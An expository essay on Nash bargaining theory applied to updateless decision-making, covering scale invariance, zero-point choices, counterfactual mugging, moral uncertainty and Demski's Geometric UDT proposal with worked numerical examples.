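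Roth shows that scale invariance also allows Pareto optimality to be replaced by the demand that both people gain something, which is usually considered more elementary. Suppose a rule selects (2, 2) although (4, 4) is available. Now halve everyone's utilities. The halved set lies inside the original one and still contains (2, 2), because (4, 4) has become (2, 2). Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore requires the rule to select (2, 2) again, but scale invariance requires it to select (1, 1). So a rule that meets both conditions cannot leave such an improvement unused.

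To apply the theorem to an agent choosing a policy, we replace people with worlds and the no-cooperation outcome with the zero-point policy. Convexity requires that the agent can choose between policies at random. Symmetry gives every world equal weight, so an agent whose worlds differ in probability has to drop the symmetry assumption.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has attracted more criticism than any other condition. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, explains that losing options can weaken a person's bargaining position even if nobody would have chosen those options. Suppose two people can divide 10 units of utility in any way. Nash's solution is (5, 5), and it stays the same if the second person can now get at most 5. The main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, divides each person's gain by the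 most that person could get and makes the smaller of the two fractions as large as possible. It also selects (5, 5) in the original problem, but about (6.7, 3.3) after the restriction.

The rival rule is also scale invariant, because a change of unit rescales the gain and the maximum by the same factor, so scale invariance alone does not single out the product. But the objection is about bargaining power, and an agent that chooses one policy for several worlds is not negotiating with anyone. It is less clear why such an agent should change its choice when it loses a policy it was not going to adopt.

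Nakamura adds that if there is already a welfare function for judging outcomes, this criticism no longer applies to independence of irrelevant alternatives, and scale invariance becomes the questionable condition. The same holds between worlds. If the agent knows that a dollar matters equally on heads and on tails, a scale-invariant rule makes it ignore that knowledge.

### Which rankings do not depend on scale?

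Nash's theorem is about choosing one best point from a set. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, asked which complete rankings of lists of utilities stay the same when we multiply each person's utilities by a separate positive number. They considered only continuous rankings, in which small enough changes in utilities never reverse a strict preference.

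Their answer depends on which numbers can occur and on how much the ranking must respect improvements. Weak Pareto requires that a list ranks higher if every entry in it is higher. Strong Pareto requires this even if only one entry is higher and none is lower. With worlds in place of people and gains in place of utilities, the results are:

| Possible gains | With Weak Pareto | With Strong Pareto |
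|---|---|---|
| Positive only | Weighted product, where some worlds may have no weight | Weighted product, where every world has positive weight |
| Positive or zero | Weighted product, where some worlds may have no weight | No such ranking exists |
| Any number | One world decides everything | No such ranking exists |

A product with positive weights violates strong Pareto when gains can be zero. It gives the lists (0, 1) and (0, 2) the same value, 0, and so ranks them equally, although the second is better in one world and worse in none.

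d'Aspremont and Gevers use logarithms to prove the result for positive gains. Replace every gain by its logarithm. The ranking must now stay the same when we add a separate constant to each world's numbers, so it can depend only on the differences between two lists. Any two changes that are each improvements must then also be an improvement together. Given continuity, the changes that make things better lie on one side of a flat boundary through zero, and a flat boundary corresponds to a weighted sum. Undoing the logarithms turns the weighted sum into a weighted product.

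For an agent with positive gains in every world, this is a stronger argument for the product than Nash's, because it does not assume symmetry. If the agent requires a continuous ranking that respects improvements and does not depend on units, it can choose only the exponents. The theorem gives no reason to set them equal to the probabilities. It does not apply to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because that rule divides gains by the highest gains available. How the rule ranks two policies can therefore change with the other options, so it does not supply a single ranking of lists of gains.

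The arbitrariness of units also doesn't force the agent to accept the invariance condition, since an agent with scale factors can adjust them whenever it changes units. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, notes that several writers, himself included, have questioned whether the way we can measure utility determines which invariance conditions a ranking must meet. The theorem applies to an agent that has no scale factors or refuses to use them.

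### What happens when gains can be negative

The result for gains of any sign is more surprising. Weymark and Tsui proved it with complicated functional equations. Nebel gives a simpler proof, which goes as follows for two worlds.

We can compare each pair of gains with (0, 0). Rescaling can turn any pair into any other pair with the same pattern of signs, such as (1, −5) into (3, −2), but it leaves (0, 0) unchanged. All pairs with the same pattern must therefore compare with (0, 0) in the same way. They cannot all be exactly as good as (0, 0), because some of them are better than others in both worlds. So the pairs with a given pattern are either all better than (0, 0) or all worse.

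By weak Pareto, two gains are better than (0, 0) and two losses are worse. That leaves the patterns with one gain and one loss. Suppose both of these are worse than (0, 0). Then so is (0, −1), because it is worse in both worlds than a pair such as (1, −½), and so is every other pair with one zero and one loss. By continuity, (0, −1) must also be worse than pairs that are close enough to (0, 0). We can therefore find small positive numbers d and e such that

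(0, −1) is worse than (−d, 0), and (−d, 0) is worse than (0, −e).

Multiplying the gains in world 2 by e turns the first comparison into "(0, −e) is worse than (−d, 0)", which contradicts the second. A similar argument shows that the two mixed patterns cannot both be better than (0, 0). So one is better than (0, 0) and the other is worse, and the sign of the gain in a single world, which we label world 1, determines every comparison with (0, 0).

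World 1 also determines which of two pairs is better when neither is (0, 0). Suppose (2, 0) and (1, 0) were equally good. Then halving the gains in world 1 repeatedly would make (1, 0) as good as (½, 0), then (¼, 0), and so on. By continuity, (2, 0) would be as good as (0, 0), which we have ruled out. So (2, 0) is better than (1, 0).

Finally, we can compare (2, x) with (1, 0) for any number x. Rescaling world 2 can bring x as close to zero as we like without changing (1, 0), and when x is close enough to zero, (2, x) is clearly better. So (2, x) must be better for every x, however great the loss in world 2.

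An agent that wants to avoid comparing scales without letting one world decide everything therefore has to consider only policies that bring a gain in every world. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so an agent that maximised the unweighted product over all policies might adopt one that is worse than the zero point in both worlds. d'Aspremont and Gevers stress that this kind of invariance retains one piece of comparable information, since the zeros cannot move. Whether an agent can use the product depends on where those zeros are. In counterfactual mugging, if refusing is the zero point, paying brings a loss of $100 on tails, so the agent cannot use the product to rank paying.

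### The exchange rate implied by the product

An agent that maximises the product still trades gains in one world against losses in another, so its choices imply an exchange rate. To find it, let gᵢ* be the gain in world i under the best policy, and consider a small change that adds dᵢ to each gain. The logarithm of the score changes by approximately

(p₁/g₁*) d₁ + (p₂/g₂*) d₂ + …

Near the best policy, the product ranks changes the same way as a weighted sum in which each world's weight is its probability divided by its gain. The scale factor kᵢ is therefore 1/gᵢ*, so a further unit of gain counts for less in a world where the gain is already large.

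Nash's example illustrates the implied weights. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and can barter but have no money. The table gives each object's value to each of them in arbitrary units. The product of their gains is highest, at 60, when Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

| Object | First owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack | Bill's value ÷ 12 | Jack's value ÷ 5 | Final owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
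| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.80 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |

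The trade gives each object to whoever values it more once we divide Bill's values by 12 and Jack's by 5. Maximising the sum of the raw values would have left the ball with Bill. If we multiplied Jack's values by ten, maximising the sum would give him everything except perhaps the pen, which both would value equally. Maximising the product would still lead to the same trade, because Jack's gain would rise to 50, and dividing his new values by 50 gives the same numbers as dividing his original values by 5.

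If the agent can choose at random between policies, the policy with the highest product also has the highest sum at the implied weights among all policies, not just nearby ones. If some policy B had a higher sum, giving B a small probability would raise the product, so the original policy would not have been the best. This can fail if the agent can't randomise. For example, if two worlds are equally likely and the only policies have gains of (10, 1), (1, 10) and (4, 4), the last has the highest product, but no weights give it the highest sum.

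This explains the "fair" prior in *Geometric UDT*, under which the policy that maximises the product also maximises expected utility. The fair probabilities are proportional to pᵢ/gᵢ*. The student's best timetable has gains of 18 and 8, so her weights are 0.6/18 and 0.4/8, which normalise to a fair prior of 40% for medicine and 60% for music. After she switches to the smaller unit for music, her gains are 18 and 8,000 and the fair prior for medicine rises to 99.85%, but she takes the same courses. Because the fair prior has to change with the units to keep the choice the same, it does not represent anyone's beliefs about the worlds.

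### Scales at which the sum and the lowest gain agree

Scott Garrabrant, whose work on geometric rationality inspired *Geometric UDT*, uses the same weights to connect the product with two other rules. One maximises the weighted sum, and the other maximises the lowest gain, as an egalitarian might. Both require a common scale. In the student's original units, the sum is largest with ten medicine courses, but the lowest gain is largest with four, when she gains 12 in each world.

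We can rescale each world's gains so that the policy with the highest product has a gain of 1 in every world. For the student, this means dividing by 18 in the medicine world and by 8 in the music world. The weighted sum at that policy is p₁ + p₂ + … = 1, and by the argument above no policy has a higher weighted sum. No policy can have a lowest gain above 1 either, because all its gains, and therefore their weighted sum, would then be above 1. At these scales, both rules allow the policy that the product selects.

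No other scales do this and also make the gains equal, apart from multiples of these scales by a common factor. If the sum is highest at a policy where the rescaled gains are equal, the sum's weights must be proportional to pᵢ/gᵢ, which is the condition for the product to be highest there. Nash's proof includes the case of two people with equal weights. He rescales the solution to (1, 1) and shows that no sum of the two rescaled gains exceeds 2.

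Other policies may tie with this one on the rescaled sum. For the student, each medicine or music course adds 0.1 to that sum, so all timetables tie at 1. Only the timetable with six medicine and four music courses raises the lowest gain to 1.

The agent has to find the best policy before it can compute these scales, so they don't measure how much one world matters compared with another. They also depend on which options are available. At the student's best timetable, one unit in the music world counts for as much as 1.5 units in the medicine world. Suppose the school changes its rules so that each music course takes up two places. She still gives six places to medicine and four to music, but the four now hold only two courses, so her gain in the music world is 4 instead of 8. One unit there now counts for 3 units in the medicine world, twice as many as before, although she would value each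 course in either world the same as she did under the old rules.

An agent that regards exchange rates as part of its values has reason to object, because a change in the timetable rules should not affect how much music matters compared with medicine. But if there is no fact about how the worlds' utilities compare, the implied rate only describes a choice the agent made for other reasons, so the rate cannot be incorrect.

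## Where should each world's zero point be placed, and how much depends on it?

The exchange rates that the product implies depend on gains, which are measured from the zeros the agent chooses. If it lowers the zero in one world, every gain there grows, and a further unit of utility in that world counts for less. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) contrasts the product with the sum in this respect. Among rankings that treat people alike and meet a few other common conditions, the sum is essentially the only one that does not depend on people's separate zeros, and the product is the only one that does not depend on their separate scales. No ranking of this kind has both properties, so an agent that avoids comparing units across worlds has to compare zeros instead.

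### A bare number or a named outcome

Placing the zero point at utility 0 has no fixed meaning, because adding 10 to all of an agent's utilities in one world leaves its preferences there unchanged. The addition does raise every gain measured from 0 in that world by 10, which can change which policy has the highest product of gains. Setting the zero point at the utility of a named policy, such as refusing to pay Omega, avoids this because that utility also rises by 10.

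Feldman (2006), in *Lost in Translation*, shows how easy it is to assume a zero point without noticing. Two people can share $90 if they agree, and will otherwise get $10 and $20. A rule that divides the money in proportion to these fallbacks gives them $30 and $60. Suppose instead that each person's utility is their dollars plus 10. The fallbacks become 20 and 30 and the total becomes 110, so the same rule gives utilities of 44 and 66, or $34 and $56. Adding the constant changes the split because ratios of utilities depend on where zero is placed. The original calculation placed it at the utility of receiving nothing, which Feldman calls "basis utility". In the second version that utility is 10, and subtracting it before dividing gives $30 and $60 again.

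Naming an outcome therefore makes the choice independent of how we write the utilities down. It does not tell us which outcome to name.

### Dividing one unit between two worlds

Suppose worlds A and B are equally likely, and the agent must divide one unit of some resource before it knows which is real. If it sets aside x for what it would want in A, its utility is x in A and 1 − x in B. With zeros at a and b, it maximises

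(x − a) × (1 − x − b).

The two gains always add up to 1 − a − b, and two numbers with a fixed total have the highest product when they are equal. So x − a = 1 − x − b, which gives x = (1 + a − b)/2.

| Zero in A | Zero in B | Best x | Gain in A | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If A's zero point is at −1, the agent sets nothing aside for A, because A is already one unit above its zero point when it receives nothing.

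If A has weight p and B has weight 1 − p, the same reasoning gives

x = a + p(1 − a − b),

or the nearest end of the range if this falls outside 0 to 1. Each world starts at its zero, and the agent divides only the remaining surplus in proportion to the weights. The zero can therefore matter more than the probability. If A is 10% likely and both zeros are 0, the agent sets aside a tenth of the resource for A. If A's zero is 0.5, it sets aside 0.55, more than half of the resource for a world that is probably not real.

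The direction of this effect is the same for any set of policies: raising a world's zero never lowers the utility that the best policy yields there. When A's zero rises from a to a′, each policy's gain in A shrinks by the factor

(U − a′)/(U − a) = 1 − (a′ − a)/(U − a),

where U is the policy's utility in A. The higher U is, the closer this factor is to 1. A policy that does worse in A than the old favourite thus loses a larger proportion of its score, and cannot overtake it.

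How much the placement of the zeros matters varies a great deal. If one policy is best in every world, it wins with any zeros below its utilities. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses the weighted product to choose between the recommendations of rival moral theories, and gives an example with a good compromise. Three options have utilities of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories, with both zeros at 0. The compromise, (0.7, 0.7), wins at any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7.

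It is also insensitive to the zeros. Moving away from it means giving up 0.7 on one theory for every 0.3 gained on the other, which raises the product only if one theory's gain over its zero is more than 7/3 times the other's. With equal credences, the first theory's zero can lie anywhere between about −0.93 and 0.4 without changing the choice. In the division problem, where the options form a straight line, almost any change in a zero changes the answer.

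### Counterfactual mugging by the product

Suppose that utility is proportional to money, and that before any payment the agent is w dollars above its zero point in both worlds. If it refuses to pay Omega, its gain is w on heads and w on tails. If it pays, its gains are w + 10,000 and w − 100. The coin is fair, so the exponents are equal and do not affect the ranking. Paying is better than refusing when

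(w + 10,000)(w − 100) > w²,

which simplifies to 9,900w > 1,000,000. The agent pays if w is more than about $101.

In general, the same calculation shows that Omega must offer more than 100w/(w − 100) dollars on heads. This threshold is $1,100 if w is 110, $200 if w is 200, and $110 if w is 1,100. If w is exactly 100, no reward is large enough, because paying reduces the gain on tails, and therefore the product, to zero. This happens in Dai's version of the game if we put the zero at an empty account, because the agent starts with a balance of $100.

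As w grows, the required reward approaches $100, which is what the sum requires when dollars count equally. More generally, the further the zeros lie below the utilities of all the available policies, the more closely the product behaves like a weighted sum. The weights depend on how low each zero is. If the zero is twice as far down in one world as in another, a unit of utility in the first world gets about half the weight. So an agent that puts the zeros "very low" to be safe still has to compare utilities between worlds, because it has to decide how low each zero should be.

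If the zero point is the outcome of refusing, paying brings a loss on tails, so the agent refuses. If the zero point is the outcome of paying, refusing brings a loss of $10,000 on heads, so the agent pays. The agent keeps to the zero-point policy whenever every alternative that improves on it in one world brings a loss in another.

None of these verdicts changes if we count the tails payoffs in cents.

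To decide whether to hand over the ring, the agent needs to know what fraction of its gain on tails, measured from its zero there, comes from the ring. It can use this fraction instead of an exchange rate, so it doesn't have to put a price on the ring. Suppose the agent is $50,000 above its zero on heads, so that Omega's $10,000 raises its gain there by 20%. Handing over the ring on tails is then worthwhile if it lowers the gain there by less than a sixth, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.

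### Why gains must not be negative

All this assumes that the agent excludes policies that bring a loss in any world. Otherwise, two losses of 4 would have a higher product than two gains of 3. Exponents do not solve this problem, because a negative number raised to a power such as one half is not a real number.

Leaving these policies out makes each world's zero the minimum utility that world can receive. In the division problem, if A's zero is 0.9 and B's is 0, the agent sets aside at least 0.9 for A even if A has a probability of one in a million. If the zero is the outcome of refusing to pay Omega, the agent won't pay a cent on tails to get a billion dollars on heads.

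### Candidates for the zero point

When people bargain, the natural zero is what happens if they fail to agree. The forum post *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes it as the best outcome each party could get by working alone. An agent that picks a policy for several worlds has no such fallback, because the worlds do not negotiate and nothing happens "without agreement". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the same of moral theories. They treat the zero, which they call the disagreement point, as something to choose, and consider three main candidates:

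- the worst level that each party could get from the available options
- the "random dictator" lottery, which selects each party's favourite option with a probability equal to that party's weight
- an outcome fixed independently of the parties' utilities, such as doing nothing

One of their examples shows what can go wrong with the first. Abdullah has to choose among four grant proposals and is torn between two kinds of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The last three columns of the table give the products of gains from three possible zero points, assuming equal credence in the two theories. The final column also assumes that making no grant has a utility of 0 under both theories.

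| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count | Zero at worst of all four (−50, 0) | Zero at worst of the serious options (10, 0) | Zero at no grant (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 600 | 0 | 100 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 585 | 45 | 135 |
| Painful research on rats | −50 | 0 | 0 | Excluded | Excluded |

Nobody would choose the research on rats, since cash transfers are better according to both theories. Yet if Abdullah puts the zero at the worst of all four proposals, adding the research changes his decision from disease eradication to cash transfers, because it lowers the first theory's zero from 10 to −50 and so makes that theory count for less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest excluding any option that another option beats on one theory without being worse on the other, and taking the worst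 level among the rest. Putting the zero at the random-dictator lottery also avoids the problem, because a proposal that is worse on both theories is never either theory's top option. With the zero at that lottery's expected values, (15, 5), Abdullah's best choice is a lottery with a 7/9 chance of disease eradication and a 2/9 chance of leaflets.

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assume a single "origin", a state among the worst for everybody. This zero point does not shift when new options arrive, and no policy can fall below it. But such a state may not exist. For example, if two worlds' utilities are exact opposites, the worst outcome in one is the best in the other.

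Two worlds with opposite preferences also cause trouble when the zero is an available policy. Any policy that improves on it in one world does worse in the other, so no policy can bring a gain in both. *Geometric UDT* acknowledges that a single such pair keeps the product at zero even if some other policy would benefit all the remaining worlds. If each world's zero is set at its worst level instead, both gains can be positive.

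Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose another zero point for moral theories. They imagine that each theory has a representative who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the credence in that theory. The zero point is what happens if all the representatives spend their shares as they like. If the choice cannot be divided, each representative holds a lottery ticket for the decision instead. In one case, two mineshafts are flooding and two equally credible theories recommend saving different animals. The lottery between the theories' favourite options has an expected utility of 15 on one theory and 7.5 on the other, while leaving both shafts alone yields 16 and 8. The representatives therefore agree to leave both alone, although neither theory ranks that option first.

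Kaczmarek and colleagues justify their zero point by analogy with a market in which people start with property rights. They say that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in the published version of their paper, instead look for any reasonably simple disagreement point that leads to satisfactory verdicts. That is a sensible way to build a theory if we have firm opinions about the cases. But an agent that needs the product because it cannot compare its worlds is less likely to have such opinions, since judging a trade between heads and tails satisfactory already involves comparing those worlds.

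Garrabrant thinks of the zero as an achievable default world, so that everyone can be at or above it at once. This condition excludes some zeros, but in counterfactual mugging it allows either refusing or paying as the zero. He is more hopeful about finding the right zeros and probabilities than the right scales, and suggests that an account of the boundaries between agents might help with the zeros.

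Demski's candidate is the updateful policy. In counterfactual mugging that policy is to refuse, which is also the obvious reading of "doing nothing".

To compare the candidates in this case, suppose the agent can choose to pay with any probability q, and Omega awards the $10,000 on heads with probability q. The amounts below are relative to the agent's position before any payment.

| Zero point | Zero on heads | Zero on tails | Policy chosen |
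|---|---|---|---|
| Owning nothing, for an agent with $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | Pay |
| Doing nothing, or the updateful policy | $0 | $0 | Refuse |
| Worst available level in each world | $0 | −$100 | Pay with probability 1/2 |
| Random-dictator lottery | $5,000 | −$50 | Pay with probability 1/2 |

In the third row the gains are 10,000q and 100(1 − q), and their product is highest when q is 1/2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that maximising the product gives the random-dictator lottery whenever there are only two options, the parties disagree about them, and the zeros are at the worst levels. The amounts don't affect the result, so the agent would toss the same coin whether Omega offered $1 or $1 billion. The amounts do matter to an agent with $1,000 that sets its zero at owning nothing, because that zero lies below both outcomes in each world.

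### When an improbable world gets its way

Moral philosophers worry about "fanaticism", where a theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false determines what they do because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. The product blocks the simplest version, because multiplying all the utilities in an improbable world by a million doesn't change the ranking of policies. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a party with very little weight can still get its way for some placements of the zero points.

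Let R be the best policy in world 1, which is very likely, and S the best in world 2, which is not. The agent can also choose between R and S at random. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gains from S. Let L₁ be how much worse S is than R in world 1, and L₂ how much better it is in world 2. The agent chooses S outright if

p₂/p₁ > (L₁/g₁) × (g₂/L₂).

To see why, suppose the agent starts at S and moves a small probability e to R. The gain in world 1 rises by the fraction eL₁/g₁, and the gain in world 2 falls by the fraction eL₂/g₂. The move lowers the product if p₂L₂/g₂ is greater than p₁L₁/g₁, which is the same condition rearranged. This holds even for very small p₂ if world 1's zero is far enough below every option the agent is considering, because g₁ is then so large that switching to R raises it by only a tiny fraction.

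Suppose that, in counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, the zero on heads is the outcome of refusing and the zero on tails is $1 million below the agent's current wealth. For the policy of paying, the heads fraction L₂/g₂ is 10,000/10,000, or 1, and the tails fraction L₁/g₁ is 100/999,900. An agent that uses the product therefore pays whenever the chance of heads is above 1 in 10,000, while an agent that adds up dollars pays only if it is above 1 in 101. At a chance of 1 in 5,000, the agent that uses the product still pays, even though paying loses about $98 on average.

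Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the likely party in such a case has a very weak bargaining position. This explains the result, but they acknowledge that it will not reassure anyone who finds it objectionable. Whether the condition holds in the real cases that worry people depends on the disagreement point. They leave that question open because they find no choice of disagreement point uniquely compelling.

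### Gains from a default or sacrifices from an ideal

Even when the parties agree on a default, we can measure either how much each party gains from it or how far each falls short of its best outcome. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, recalls negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to share savings of $5 million. The larger company argued that it should get 80% because money mattered less to it, so it needed more to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that the larger company could easily give up 80% if money mattered so little to it.

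His formal example is a serving of broccoli. Bea would like all of it, while Abe wants only two thirds. Each gets nothing without an agreement, and each one's utility rises linearly from 0 to 1 as their share grows to the amount they want. The product of their gains is highest when each gets half the serving, which gives Abe a utility of 0.75 and Bea 0.5.

We now measure sacrifices from the ideal point, where both have a utility of 1. The product of their sacrifices is highest when there is no agreement and both sacrifice everything, and it is zero whenever one of them gets everything they want, so neither maximising nor minimising it works. Nalebuff instead restates Nash's axioms for sacrifices. He rescales Abe's sacrifices so that Abe and Bea each give up one unit for every unit the other is spared. He then adds inferior options, in which Abe sacrifices more, until the set is symmetrical.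 Symmetry requires equal sacrifices, and independence of irrelevant alternatives lets him remove the added options. Abe now gets a third of the serving and Bea two thirds, with utilities of 1/2 and 2/3.

| Starting point | Abe's share | Bea's share | Abe's utility | Bea's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Ideal for both | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Both calculations are scale invariant and use the same axioms, so an agent that chooses the product is also choosing to measure utility up from a default. The one difference Nalebuff sees between the two starting points is that talks can break down and leave people at the default, whereas people can rarely all reach their ideal. This is a weaker reason to start from the default when an agent is combining preferences from several possible worlds, because it will end up at its zero-point policy only if it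 chooses that policy.

Nalebuff also looks for rules that give the same answer from either starting point. Under his weakened version of Nash's axioms, the solutions these rules give must lie between two others. One maximises the sum of utilities after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, and would give Abe two thirds of the broccoli. The other equalises the rescaled utilities, and would give him two fifths.

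## What do the geometric proposals tell an updateless agent to do?

The most explicit proposal for an updateless agent that uses the product is *Geometric UDT* (updateless decision theory), which Demski posted in November 2025. It starts from a problem with superintelligent machines, whose builders will probably want them to learn what humans value because human values are too complicated to write down in advance. But learning seems to require updating on evidence, and an updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best before it had any evidence. It might go on making something nobody wants even after finding out that nobody wants it.

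Demski's procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses, each with a probability and a utility function. A hypothesis may be a single world or cover many, and inside it the agent takes the ordinary expected utility.
2. Work out what an updateful agent would do. The expected utility of that policy under each hypothesis is the zero point for that hypothesis.
3. Choose the policy with the highest product of gains over this default, leaving out any policy that brings a loss under some hypothesis.

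If d is the default policy, the agent maximises

[U₁(π) − U₁(d)] × [U₂(π) − U₂(d)] × …

One variant raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. Demski says the choice of Nash's solution over other bargaining rules is "mostly out of habit".

The essay suggests two ways to define the default. One is an updateful agent that maximises expected utility. The other is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probabilities, then does what is best if that hypothesis is true. The two defaults coincide when the evidence is conclusive but differ when it is weak. Suppose the agent ends up 80% confident that humans value rainbows, worth 100, and 20% confident that they value puppies, worth 90. An agent that maximises expected utility always makes rainbows, while one that uses Thompson sampling makes puppies one time in five.

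### Puppies and rainbows under the product

In both of Demski's examples, the evidence about whether humans value puppies or rainbows is conclusive. The table separates the two hypotheses that the weighted sum averages.

| Policy | Local: rainbow hypothesis | Local: puppy hypothesis | Local: average | Cross-world: rainbow hypothesis | Cross-world: puppy hypothesis | Cross-world: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
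| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The weighted sum is highest for learning in the first case and for rainbows everywhere in the second. The updateful policy is to make what humans value, so the zero points are 100 and 90 in both cases. With local preferences, these are already the highest utilities available, so the agent keeps the default.

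With cross-world preferences, the agent can get higher utilities under either hypothesis, but not under both at once. Let s be the expected number of worlds that the agent fills with rainbows, from 0 to 2. The utilities are 100s and 90(2 − s), so the gains over the default are 100(s − 1) and 90(1 − s). Whenever one gain is positive, the other is negative. The product of the gains is −9,000(s − 1)², which reaches its maximum of zero when s is 1.

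Geometric UDT therefore rules out making rainbows everywhere, but it does not single out learning. Making the opposite of what humans value also fills one world with rainbows and one with puppies, so its utilities and their product are the same as the default's. The agent needs a further rule, such as keeping the default in a tie. Nash's theorem does not help here because, as *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) spells out, it assumes that some available point is strictly better than the zero point for every party.

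People whose preferences fit the example exactly would not mind the opposite policy, so the tie is less alarming than it looks. If they cared even slightly more about their own world than about the other, the opposite policy would be worse than the default under both hypotheses.

### A case with gains from trade

The agent gains nothing by bargaining in either of these examples, because it only keeps the default. Demski describes how a trade could work, with some rainbows made in exchange for some puppies, but gives no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Preferences are cross-world again, and the hypotheses are equally likely, but each world is now better suited to the other world's favourite. Filling the rainbow world with rainbows is worth 100, and filling it with puppies is worth 180. Filling the puppy world with rainbows is worth 200, and filling it with puppies is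 worth 90.

| Policy | Rainbow hypothesis | Puppy hypothesis | Average | Product of gains | Average, puppy utility ÷ 10 | Product, puppy utility ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans value (default) | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Swap | 200 | 180 | 190 | 9,000 | 109 | 900 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 | Excluded | 150 | Excluded |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 270 | 135 | Excluded | 13.5 | Excluded |

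The swap, making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, doubles the utility under both hypotheses. It has the highest average and the highest product of the four policies, and no mixture of them has a higher product. Dividing the puppy utilities by ten changes only the unit, but making rainbows everywhere then has the highest average. The swap still has the highest product. It would also have the highest sum as long as one unit of puppy utility counted for between 5/9 and 20/9 of a unit of rainbow utility.

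The swap is a strange policy to live under, because people who love rainbows see their universe fill up with puppies, and in return rainbows would have filled a universe that does not exist. This is a good trade if they care about both worlds equally. But if they care only about their own world and the agent wrongly assumes they care about both, the swap gives them nothing under either hypothesis. The default protects people only to the extent that the agent measures their gains from it with accurate utility functions.

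*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) contains a similar trade between agents in different universes who care about what happens in each other's. Each agent is equally likely to have either of two sets of values, and chooses between two actions. The selfish action is worth 3 by the agent's own values and nothing by the other set. The cooperative action is worth 2 by both. If an agent has ten counterparts and everyone acts selfishly, its expected utility is 18, which is 3 from its own action plus 15 from the half of the others expected to share its values. If everyone cooperates, it is 2 plus 20, or 22. With only one counterpart, selfishness yields 4.5 and cooperation 4, so trade isn't worthwhile. The agent loses 1 by cooperating and gains only 0.5 in expectation from its counterpart's cooperation.

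### The honest prior and the fair prior

In *Geometric UDT*, the agent uses its honest prior to work out the default. Bargaining then produces the fair prior, under which the chosen policy has the highest expected utility. Demski concludes that the agent still acts like an ordinary updateless agent, but with different probabilities.

In the example with gains from trade, the swap brings gains of 100 and 90. Dividing the honest probabilities by these gains gives a fair prior of 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies, or about 47% and 53%. After the change of units, the fair prior shifts to about 8% and 92%, so the swap is still the best option.

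Demski's own cross-world example shows that a fair prior may not be enough to determine the choice. The example has no gains to divide by, but the only prior that makes the default optimal is again 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies. Under that prior, every policy has the same expected utility, about 94.7, so an agent with only the fair prior to go on could still make rainbows everywhere. The rule against falling below the default under any hypothesis prevents this. The fair prior describes a choice the agent has already made by bargaining, and here it describes that choice incompletely.

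### Why not make whatever is cheaper?

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* objected that the ordinary updateless answer to the cross-world example is correct. If people want rainbows, or puppies, equally in both worlds, then it does not matter which world the agent is in, so the agent has no reason to find out. It should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

Demski's reply depends on what the 50% stands for. If it means that we care equally about rainbows and puppies, Demski agrees that the agent should make rainbows. If it is instead our credence about which of the two we truly value, the best thing for us is for the agent to serve our true values. Demski argues that we can know Geometric UDT is better by those values, "whatever they are".

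The figures do not support Demski's claim. If our true values are the cross-world rainbow ones, making rainbows everywhere yields 200 and learning yields 100. Learning is better only if we value puppies. Geometric UDT guarantees that we do no worse than with an updateful agent, but not that we do no worse than by making rainbows everywhere. Demski's claim would be true if we counted only what happens in the actual world. Rainbow lovers would then get 100 from either policy, and puppy lovers would get 90 from learning and nothing from making rainbows. But people who count only the actual world have local preferences, and for them learning already maximises the weighted sum.

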